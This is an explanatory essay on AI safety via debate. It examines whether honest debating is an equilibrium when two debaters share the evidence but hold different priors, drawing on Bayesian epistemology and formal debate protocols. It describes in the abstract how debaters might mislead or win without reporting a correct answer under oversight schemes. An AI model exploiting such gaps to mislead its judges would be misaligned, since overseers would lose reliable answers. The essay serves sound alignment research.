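# What counts as the honest strategy in AI debate when the correct answer depends on the prior

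## How does AI debate work, and where does a prior enter?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a model that imitates one, and the judge's decision determines both systems' rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method.

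Debate is meant to repair a weakness in ordinary training by human feedback, where a person rates a system's output. Such training works for a simulated robot doing a backflip but fails for a thousand-page proof, because the person may miss the one false step. In a debate, a second system as capable as the first could point out that step, the first could reply, and the two could go on until they disagree about something small enough for the person to settle.

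### The rules

In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge follows an instruction in plain language, for which Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can answer a user's question without a debate.

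"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Two debaters answer, Alice with Alaska and Bob with Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, but Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point that the judge can check, without listing every consideration for and against the two places. The idea is that strong opponents will pick the line that decides the matter, much as an onlooker can watch one game of Go between strong players and learn something about all the games they might have played.

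Each debater in this game chooses which answer to defend, so neither is assigned to mislead the judge, and both may defend the same answer. A debater may also answer that the question is too hard, provided it can defend that answer against an opponent who claims to know the answer. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

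### Why honest play might be an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. Training pushes each debater towards strategies that beat its current opponent, so if training settles, it should settle near an equilibrium. A strategy here covers a debater's behaviour over all the questions it may meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines equilibrium over whole policies, so that neither debater can raise its expected reward by adopting a different policy.

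The hope that honesty is an equilibrium rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the claim holds and both debaters give the true answer and defend it equally well, so that each wins half the time. If one switches to a false answer, its opponent can expose the flaw, and its chance of winning falls below half, so neither debater gains by switching. If both lie, either could do better by switching to the truth and exposing the other, so two liars are not at an equilibrium.

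"AI Safety via Debate" stresses that whether its central claim holds is an empirical question, and it reports a small piece of evidence for the claim. The experiment trained a judge model to name a handwritten digit from a few visible pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one correct and one false, and took turns revealing six pixels in all. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games.

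Every image in that experiment has a correct label. Theorists have since proved versions of the hope for particular rules of play. Most recently, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. This work also uses correctness as its standard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as a success if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, and Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. That definition is harder to apply when two careful people can agree on all the evidence and still give different answers.

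### Bayes' rule in odds form

How this can happen is easiest to see with a little arithmetic. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion, and the posterior is the probability after counting it. Odds are another way of writing a probability: a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes the form

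posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists this odds form among its principal rules of inference. In *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, Pauker (2005) calculates the likelihood ratio for a positive result from a single unbiased study by dividing the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) by its false-positive rate. A study with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 10.

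### The training-method example

Suppose an AI company asks two debaters whether a new training method really beats the baseline, which is the method already in use. A test has favoured the new method. Both debaters accept the test and put its likelihood ratio at 10, but they disagree about the prior.

One debater takes the prior from the record of all claimed improvements to training methods, 5% of which turned out to be real. The other takes it from only the claimed improvements whose mechanism survived ablation tests, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see whether the gain disappears. Of these, 50% turned out to be real. A reference class is a group of past cases whose frequency serves as the prior for a new case, so the first is the broad-class debater and the second is the narrow-class debater. All these frequencies are invented for illustration.

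| | Broad-class debater | Narrow-class debater |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | all claimed improvements | those that survived ablation tests |
| Prior | 5% | 50% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 19 | 1 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Posterior odds | 10 to 19 | 10 to 1 |
| Posterior | 10/29, about 34% | 10/11, about 91% |
| "Does it really beat the baseline?" | probably not | probably yes |

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 2,000 methods from the broad class, 100 are real improvements. The test passes 50 of those and 95 of the other 1,900, so 50 of the 145 methods that pass are real improvements. Of 2,000 methods from the narrow class, 1,000 are real improvements. The test passes 500 of those and 50 of the other 1,000, so 500 of the 550 methods that pass are real improvements.

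The narrow-class debater uses more of what is known about the method, but the broad-class debater can accept that the method survived its ablation tests and still object. It can argue that few methods have gone through such tests and that developers publish only the successes, so a frequency from that record is weak evidence. Philosophers of probability have long disputed whether any fact settles the choice between reference classes. The example doesn't depend on resolving that dispute, because the debaters can agree on every observation about this method and still reach probabilities on opposite sides of 50%.

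The break-even prior in this example is 1/11, or about 9% (odds of 1 to 10). With that prior, the claim is as likely to be true as false after the test result. Anyone should answer yes if their prior is higher than this and no if it is lower.

Real research shows the same dependence. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) argues that a claimed finding's chance of being true depends on the ratio of true to false hypotheses that researchers in the field test, which varies a lot. In one of his examples, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten are truly linked. A positive result from a study with 60% power raises a variant's odds of being linked 12-fold, but its chance is still only about 12 in 10,000. If a hypothesis starts with an even chance of being true, a positive result from a well-conducted clinical trial raises that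 chance to about 85%.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) is closer to the training-method example. It compares 20 published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Six came out nominally ahead at 1.2 billion parameters. Two of the six passed a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those two held up at three billion parameters. One in 20 happens to match the invented 5%, though the researchers do not claim that their set is random or exhaustive. They compare their result with an earlier survey in which about five of more than 40 modifications gave a meaningful improvement. That is at most about one in eight, and with a prior of one in eight, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a posterior of about 59%. The two surveys used different tests of success, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference,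 but even these two sensible sources give priors on either side of the break-even prior.

### Where the prior enters the game

Irving and colleagues recognised a related problem, that many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows only one. They propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they have narrowed the dispute to a single consideration. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition.

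Bayes' rule fits that condition rather well. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so the two debaters can write out this sum for the judge and compare it term by term. Since they agree on the evidence, they can disagree only about the prior, and the judge has nothing comparable to the passport office to consult about that. The rule about stated confidence has the same problem, since an answer of 91% is overconfident by the standard of the broad class and about right by the standard of the narrow one. Neither debater has told a lie that the other could refute, so the step on which the argument for an honest equilibrium depended no longer holds.

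One way to settle which prior to use is to write it into the rules. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define a debate game in which chance draws the state of the world from a known prior distribution. In the simple version they analyse, the judge knows that distribution and updates on it correctly, and each debater loses reward according to how far its answer lies from the judge's final belief. The right prior is then the one that generated the world. But a company asking about its new training method has no such distribution to give the judge.

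Without it, the judge brings a prior of its own. Irving and colleagues treat this mainly as a danger, asking whether any argument could dislodge a false belief the judge already holds. Experimenters have begun to measure this prior. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) asked judges what they believed about a topic before any debate began. But in the training-method example, a judge could start at either 5% or 50% without being biased.

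### Three things "honest" could mean

A claim is prior-relative if its correct answer on the agreed evidence changes with the prior. For such a claim, the instruction "give the correct answer" is too incomplete for a debater to follow, and there are at least three ways to complete it.

Honesty could mean that a debater reports its own credence, the probability it gives to the claim. The broad-class debater would then say "about 34%, so probably not", and the narrow-class debater "about 91%, so probably yes". Both would be honest, but the zero-sum reward would still make one of them lose. This reading requires debaters to have beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) assumes that they do, since it measures its models' beliefs before a debate and then lets the models choose which side to defend.

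Honesty could instead mean defending the answer that follows from the judge's idealised prior, the one the judge would hold after unlimited, competent reflection. Both debaters would then give the same answer, whatever they believed themselves. They would say "about 34%" if reflection led the judge to the broad class, "about 91%" if it led to the narrow one, and "about 71%" if it led to a prior in between, such as 20%.

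Or honesty could mean disclosing how the answer depends on the prior. Both debaters would say something like "The test multiplies the odds by ten. That makes the claim about 34% likely if the prior comes from all claimed improvements, and about 91% likely if it comes from those that survived ablation tests. The answer changes to yes at a prior of about 9%." Pauker similarly advises researchers to publish the likelihood ratio of their result along with an estimate of the odds before the study.

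When the evidence is strong enough, the choice hardly matters. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000 instead of 10, the broad-class debater would reach about 98% and the narrow-class debater 99.9%. Both would answer yes on their own credence, the judge's idealised prior would also give yes if it were anywhere near theirs, and a debater disclosing the dependence on the prior would have little to report. At a ratio of 10, the debaters disagree because the evidence is good but not overwhelming, which is usual for a single favourable test of a new training method.

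## Is there a fact about which prior is right?

Whether a new training method beats the baseline is a matter of fact, and a large enough trial might settle it. Until then, a debater can only give the probability that the present evidence supports, and it is less clear that there is a fact about which probability that is. If two debaters answer 34% and 91%, at most one is right if the evidence supports exactly one probability, but both could be right if it supports several.

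### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness, as Schoenfield (2014) defines it in *Permission to Believe*, is the philosophical view that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, a rational person with that evidence can take only one attitude to the proposition. The attitude might be belief, suspended judgement or a credence such as 0.78. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. Forrester (2024) points out in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that one exception is enough to refute uniqueness.

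Schoenfield borrows a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen in which palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems harsh to call all but one camp irrational. Forrester lists three replies open to a defender of uniqueness. The palaeontologists may have different evidence after all, the evidence may support a single imprecise credence that covers their views, or some of them may have made a mistake.

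It is hard to rule out that people who disagree have different evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, but each has a lifetime of other experience that may bear on what they should believe about the suspect. Schoenfield accepts that this explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains them all, because palaeontologists can share nearly all the evidence that bears on dinosaurs. If the small remaining differences in their lives counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores.

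She also objects to the precision that uniqueness requires. Applied to credences, it implies that exactly one real number is the rational credence that there are more than 300 elephants. General principles such as "infer to the best explanation" don't produce that number, so a defender of uniqueness has to accept it as a brute fact.

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) contains the best-known argument against permissivism. Suppose the evidence permits either believing or disbelieving a claim, and one pill causes belief while another causes disbelief. Taking one of the pills at random would then lead to a belief that the evidence permits, just as studying the evidence would. So a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying the evidence, which is absurd for anyone who wants the truth.

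Schoenfield replies that what a person should believe depends partly on her epistemic standards, the ways of weighing evidence that she expects to lead to the truth. For a Bayesian, these are her prior and conditional probabilities. A random pill might give her a belief that conflicts with her standards, or replace them with ones she now thinks less reliable, so she has good reason to refuse it. Neither she nor a defender of uniqueness can defend their standards without relying on them. Meacham, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, and Brueckner and Bundy, in *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"*, also conclude that White's arguments fail.

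Schoenfield's reply relies on one person's own standards, and she grants that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. So her view could entitle each debater to keep its own prior, but a company couldn't use it to decide which debater's answer to reward.

Thomas Kelly defends permissivism differently in *Evidence Can Be Permissive*. William James held that believers have two goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and Kelly suggests that people who weigh these goals differently may rationally reach different credences. Horowitz (2018), in *Epistemic Value and the Jamesian Goals*, argues that the standard theory of epistemic value does not allow this. Part of the difficulty is that the usual measures of accuracy are designed so that someone with a credence of 60% expects 60% to score best. Two people who start from 60% will both stay there, even if they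 use different measures. They would reach different answers only if they started from different credences, and whether they can rationally do so is what is in dispute.

The argument from precision is persuasive for small gaps. The same evidence could plausibly permit both 60% and 62%, but it is harder to accept that it permits both 34% and 91%. Defenders of uniqueness would still have a much stronger case if they had a rule that produced the right prior.

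### Rules for choosing a prior

Objective Bayesians, who hold that rationality requires more of priors than consistency, have proposed several such rules. The oldest is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to expect one than another. Its results depend on how one describes the possibilities. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes. Suppose the cubes have sides of up to one foot and nothing else is known. Indifference about side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under half a foot. But a cube's side is under half a foot exactly when its volume is under 1/8 of a cubic foot, and indifference about volume gives that a probability of 1/8.

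E. T. Jaynes generalised the principle. His rule is to choose, from all the distributions that fit what is known, the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The rule is useful when something is known, such as an average. When nothing is known beyond the list of *n* cases, it gives each case a probability of 1/*n*, so the prior still depends on how the cases are listed. If the cases are "the method works" and "the method does not work", the prior that it works is 1/2. If the first case is split into "it works by speeding up training" and "it works by improving the final model", the prior that it works becomes 2/3.

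Jaynes answered that a problem sometimes has symmetries that favour one description. For example, if a problem is the same whether lengths are measured in feet or metres, the prior should not depend on the unit. This settles some questions in physics and statistics, but the question of whether a training method works has no comparable symmetry.

Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, seems to avoid the need for a list of cases because it covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^−*L*, so hypotheses with shorter programs start out more probable. But the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis depends on the machine that runs it. A universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching between universal machines changes that length by at most a constant, which is the same for every hypothesis.

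That constant stops mattering with unlimited data, but it can decide the answer when there is little data. A 5% prior means odds of 1 to 19, so raising it to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, or about 2^4.2. A change of just over four bits in the relative lengths of two programs is enough to do that, and translation programs between ordinary programming languages are far longer than four bits. Requiring a "natural" machine doesn't settle the choice, because nobody has found a definition of "natural" that picks out a single machine. Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute exactly.

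### The reference class problem

Statisticians more often take a prior from past cases, as both debaters did in the training-method example. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His advice would favour the narrow class in that example if its record is reliable, but the broad-class debater objected that it is not.

Even with perfect records for each class, Reichenbach's rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 50% of methods that survived ablation tests were real improvements, as were 10% of methods that researchers had tried only on small models. The new method belongs to both classes, and nobody has kept a record of methods that belong to both. Neither class is narrower, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between 50% and 10%.

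It is tempting to blame this on treating probabilities as frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a version of the problem arises on every main interpretation of probability:

- Frequentists define a probability as a frequency within a class, so they have to choose the class.
- On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and someone has to decide which cases are equally possible.
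- On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly a statement of the evidence supports a claim. In Rudolf Carnap's versions, the result depends on the language chosen for stating both.
- On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. One must then decide which features belong to the set-up: any training run, for example, or only a run by this team with this mechanism.
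- Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's credence. If they allow any consistent credences, they need no reference class, but they also give no advice about which credence to have. If they require credences to match known frequencies or chances, they must choose which ones.

Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. A method has one probability of working given that it survived ablation tests and another given only that someone claimed an improvement, and neither raises a reference class problem. The debaters could accept both numbers, but they would still have to decide which one to use for this method, and Hájek grants that this practical problem remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that reinterpreting probabilities as credences does not help, because the hard question is which objective considerations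 should constrain credences.

### Common priors and Aumann's theorem

Economists often set this question aside by assuming a common prior, which means that people assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Many models of trade and auctions make this assumption, as do payment schemes meant to draw out honest reports.

Under this assumption, two people can reach agreement by sharing their credences, without showing each other any data. Suppose that Ana and Ben both start with a 50% credence that a method works. Each runs a private test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and the tests err independently. Ana's test favours the method, so her credence rises to 80%. Ben's counts against it, so his falls to 20%. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Ana can work out that Ben saw an unfavourable result, so she multiplies her odds of 4 to 1 by a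 likelihood ratio of 1/4 and gets even odds. Ben reasons in the same way, and both end at 50%.

Robert Aumann proved the general result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have a common prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof in words.

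In every possible situation where it is common knowledge that Ana's credence is *a* and Ben's is *b*, Ana's credence is *a*, whatever she has observed. If she knew only that she was in one of these situations, her credence would still be *a*, because it would be an average of credences that all equal *a*. By the same reasoning, if Ben knew only that, his would be *b*. But they would then have exactly the same information, and a common prior would give them the same credence, so *a* equals *b*.

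The last step depends on the common prior. If Ana had started at 5% and Ben at 50%, the two test results would have cancelled out and left them at 5% and 50%, with nothing more to learn from each other. Cowen and Hanson review many extensions of the theorem, which give similar results for people who are only fairly sure of each other's opinions, who try to correct their biases, or who cannot work out all the consequences of what they know. These results don't hold for people with different priors.

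So it matters whether rational people must have a common prior. Stephen Morris reviewed the arguments for the assumption in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) and found none of them compelling. In his view, rationality requires a person's beliefs to be consistent and to respond properly to evidence, but it doesn't require different people to have the same prior.

Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) raises a further difficulty. A prior is supposed to describe what people believed before they received their private information, but in many applications there was no such time. The prior is then only a mathematical summary of their present beliefs, and it is unclear why two people's summaries should match. Aumann published a reply that year, and Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) cites that reply for the argument that rational people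 with the same information should have the same beliefs, a premise that permissivists reject.

Economists have since found a way to test for a common prior that doesn't depend on an earlier time when people shared it. In a model with finitely many possibilities, people's present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to profit. Two people who openly hold credences of 34% and 91% fail this test. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays one dollar if the method works. The more confident person expects to gain about 31 cents by buying it, and the other expects to gain about 26 cents by selling it. The test answers Gul's worry about what a common prior means, but failing it doesn't show that either person is irrational.

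### Is it honest to keep disagreeing?

Cowen and Hanson try to make progress without deciding which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others. They don't mean that people lie, since most people who disagree believe what they say.

Cowen and Hanson start from evidence that people overrate themselves. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People who each assume they reason better than others will disagree endlessly, even if their opinions came from chance influences. But the same people criticise self-serving beliefs in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, and that the people involved don't see this because they deceive themselves.

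They object that a self-favouring prior favours a person merely for being that person. John's prior might imply that he reasons better than Mary, but also that if he had been Mary, then Mary would reason better than John. Such a prior doesn't rest on anything that could be a reason to trust John, such as his education or eyesight.

Many disputes over priors don't have this form. The broad-class debater in the training-method example thinks that the record of all claimed improvements is the better guide. It could think the same if the two debaters swapped places, so the prior doesn't favour the debater who holds it. Someone who openly accepts permissivism also need not be breaking a standard that they apply to others. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must revise a belief on meeting someone equally able and informed who rejects it. Jackson and LaFore cite David Christensen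 as holding that one must and Kelly as holding that one need not. Cowen and Hanson may well be right about typical disagreements, but their argument doesn't show that every dispute about a prior is dishonest.

Hanson's later paper doesn't depend on self-flattery. It asks what a person should believe about where their own prior came from. Hanson introduces a pre-prior, a probability distribution that covers both the state of the world and which prior each person receives. A person is "pre-rational" if their prior equals the pre-prior updated on the fact that nature gave everyone the priors they have:

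*q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

Here *q*ᵢ is person *i*'s pre-prior, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the priors that everyone received, and *E* is any event.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ana's prior gives an infinite universe a probability of 80% and Ben's gives it 30%. By the formula, Ana's pre-prior must give it 80% if she received the 80% prior and Ben the 30% one, and 30% if the priors were swapped. So she has to believe that her prior would have been lower only in circumstances where an infinite universe was less likely. If she thinks she got her prior from her upbringing or a genetic lottery, and that neither had anything to do with the size of the universe, then the two probabilities should be equal, so her beliefs contradict each other. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where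 their priors came from must have the same prior.

Hanson writes in his later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that nearly everyone who hears the argument seems persuaded. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. One weakness is that pre-rationality requires only consistency. Ana can meet it by changing either her prior or her beliefs about where it came from, and the formula doesn't determine which. Hanson argues for changing the prior because scientific accounts of inheritance and culture give little reason to think that one person's starting beliefs track the truth better than another's.

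The strongest reply comes from Schoenfield, who asks what a person should do on learning that an irrelevant influence, such as a religious upbringing, caused a belief. Schoenfield distinguishes two reasons for losing confidence. The person might discover a significant chance that the belief is irrational, for example because someone may have drugged her before she solved a logic problem. Or she might set her reasoning aside and see a significant chance that the belief is false. Schoenfield accepts only the first as a general reason to give up a belief. A permissivist cannot accept the second, because it would require people to give up their beliefs in every permissive case, even without an irrelevant influence. If both astronomers' priors are reasonable, Schoenfield's view allows Ana to keep hers even after learning that she got it by chance.

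Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against someone who already doubts permissivism. It is also useful to a permissivist, because it gives people who disagree something more to investigate. The two debaters in the training-method example can ask how each came to trust its reference class. The broad-class debater already does this when it complains about unpublished failures.

### When more evidence settles the matter

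Differences between priors often matter less as evidence accumulates. If the new training method passed a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 10, the debaters' probabilities would rise from 34% and 91% to 84% and 99%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 19, but both would answer yes.

*Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, 1962) proves that if two people give zero probability to the same events and watch the same endless series of observations, each is certain that their predictions about the rest of the series will become arbitrarily close. The condition about zero is necessary because no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. The theorem also sets no limit on how many observations this takes, which is a serious limitation for a company that has one test result and must decide this week.

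People seem to have a rough sense of this convergence. Before another test, someone with a 50% prior should expect the result to raise the credence of someone at 5%. If the test passes half of real improvements and 5% of the others, the person at 50% should expect that credence to rise to about 11% on average. The person at 5% expects no average change in their own credence. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) found experimentally that people expect evidence to bring others closer to their own prior, but that the size of the shift they expect depends less on the quality of the evidence than theory predicts.

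In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz show that people with different priors may still disagree after seeing unlimited evidence. Standard results on learning assume that people know how probable each observation is if a claim is true and if it is false. Acemoglu and colleagues let people be slightly unsure of these probabilities, and prove that even a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty can leave a large, permanent disagreement, depending on the form of the uncertainty.

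Suppose a new method beats the baseline in 60% of a million benchmark runs. Ana and Ben both began with a 50% credence that it is a real improvement. Ana thinks a long-run rate of 60% is nine times as probable for a real improvement as for a useless method, so she ends at 90%. Ben suspects that the benchmark favours anything new, so he thinks the rate is equally probable either way and stays at 50%. Another million runs would measure the rate more precisely without showing what causes it. Ana and Ben now both give the method a 60% chance of winning the next run, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies, but they still disagree about whether it is a real improvement.

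### Three cases

When two debaters appear to agree on the evidence but give different answers, their disagreement has three possible explanations, and "the correct answer" means something different in each.

The debaters may have evidence they haven't shared. Perhaps the broad-class debater has read about several methods that survived ablation tests and later failed, and counts this as part of its prior. The correct answer is then the posterior given everything the two of them know, and both opening answers can be wrong even though each was reasonable. Debate suits this case because each side has a reason to bring out the evidence that helps it. According to Cowen and Hanson, if two people with a common prior exchange honest estimates, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one they just gave. So if Ana can reliably predict that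 Ben's next estimate will be below hers, unshared evidence alone does not explain their disagreement.

One prior may also be right but hard to identify, even after the debaters have shared everything they know. The correct answer is then the posterior that follows from that prior, even if no one can find it. If the right prior were 50%, the correct answer would be 91%, and a debater that said 34% would be wrong, though it may not have misreported any observation or made an arithmetic mistake. Its opponent could argue for the narrow class but would have no agreed calculation to show the judge, because indifference, maximum entropy and Solomonoff's prior all leave choices open.

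In the remaining case, several priors are permissible, and no single number is the correct answer. If the permissible priors run from 5% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 10 makes every posterior from about 34% to 91% permissible. Answers outside that range are still wrong. An answer of 99% would need a prior of about 91%, and an answer of 10% would need a prior of about 1%. But because the range extends to both sides of 50%, neither "probably yes" nor "probably no" is correct unless the debater states the prior behind it.

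## Against what ground truth do the existing guarantees measure honesty?

Existing theorems about honest debaters define honesty by first specifying a ground truth, meaning which answers are correct. In the earliest result, the ground truth is the answer to a mathematical problem. In later results, it is usually the output of a procedure that consults people, who have priors.

### A mathematical problem

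Irving and colleagues backed their 2018 proposal with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may use unlimited computing power.

On its own, *H* can answer the problems in the class P. If a single AI system can give *H* a proposed solution to check, *H* can answer the problems in NP, which include those whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With two debaters, one chooses a statement *x* to make *H* answer yes, and the other replies with a statement *y* to make it answer no. The result is yes if some *x* makes *H* answer yes whatever *y* is. Each further turn adds another layer of this kind. When the number of turns can grow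 polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose debater A claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). A must say how many lie in each half of the range. If it admits there are four up to 8, it has to claim three between 9 and 16. Debater B points to that half, and A must divide it again. After two more rounds, A might be claiming that one of the numbers 15 and 16 is prime. A has to say which, and *H* checks that number. For primes of up to 100 digits, about 330 halvings would lead to a single number, although nobody could count the primes one by one.

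Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in the debate solves it. The problem determines the correct answer before the judge is chosen, just as there are six primes up to 16 whoever judges the debate.

The training-method example becomes a problem in this sense only when someone adds a prior. If one programs *H* to apply Bayes' rule with a 5% prior, honest debaters would answer no, and with a 50% prior they would answer yes. Both games satisfy the theorem, but they are about different problems. Irving and colleagues call these complexity arguments only analogies, because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

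### A procedure that consults people

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes human judgement in its formal model and limits the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation. It starts from a procedure, a list of instructions in plain language that would answer the question if someone carried it out in full. Some steps consult a human oracle, which represents human judgement and answers any yes-or-no question. Because people disagree, the oracle may answer at random, with some probability of yes for each question. The procedure decides a class of questions if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 whenever the correct answer is yes, and below 1/3 whenever the correct answer is no.

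Debater A claims that the procedure would say yes with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this. The debate then runs as follows:

1. At each step of the procedure, A states the probability that the result of this step is yes, given the earlier results it depends on.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, which is random as long as one of the copies was honest.
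3. If this number is no larger than A's stated probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. B can stop the debate at any step and object to A's probability. If the step is a question for the oracle, the judge puts it to people many times. A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability it stated, and B wins if it is not.
5. If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

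Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Suppose A leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters look at only that study, and A wins if about three-quarters of them find one.

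The theorem covers questions that the procedure decides. If the correct answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. If the correct answer is no, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the procedure, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

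The procedure must not be too sensitive to the oracle. If the oracle's probabilities change by at most *δ*, the procedure's chance of outputting yes must change by less than *Kδ*, for some constant *K*. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of *K* but does not depend on the procedure's length. With the constants in the published protocol, a single objection still requires millions of answers even when *K* is 1.

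The ground truth is what the procedure would output if it consulted the oracle. In the caffeine debate, A only needs to predict how many raters will think the study is flawed, so nobody establishes whether it is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which presents the same results, describes them as covering any computation that "can be correctly judged with queries to human judgement". The results don't address whether that judgement is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the problem of whether debate can tolerate an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

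### When the judges hold different priors

Suppose the procedure consists of asking a randomly chosen judge whether the new training method probably beats the baseline. All the judges accept that the test has a likelihood ratio of 10. Half of them hold the 5% prior, reach 34% and answer no. The other half hold the 50% prior, reach 91% and answer yes. The procedure returns yes with probability 1/2, which is neither above 2/3 nor below 1/3, so it doesn't decide the question and the theorem doesn't apply.

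The debaters can still play the game. If A states a probability of 2/3, B can object, and A will lose when only about half the judges answer yes. If A states 1/2, B has no good objection, and the shared random number decides the debate with even odds. The rules therefore reward A for describing the panel accurately, but the answer about the training method is random.

A procedure that asked more judges and took the majority view would do no better with an evenly split panel. With a slightly uneven panel it makes a large difference:

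| Share of judges with the 50% prior | Chance that one judge answers yes | Chance that most of 101 judges answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | about 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | about 98% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% |

With one judge, the procedure decides the question only in the top and bottom rows. With 101 judges, it also decides the question when 40% or 60% of the panel hold the 50% prior, and the theorem applies in full. But the correct answer is no for one of those panels and yes for the other, so a company could change the ground truth by replacing a fifth of its judges.

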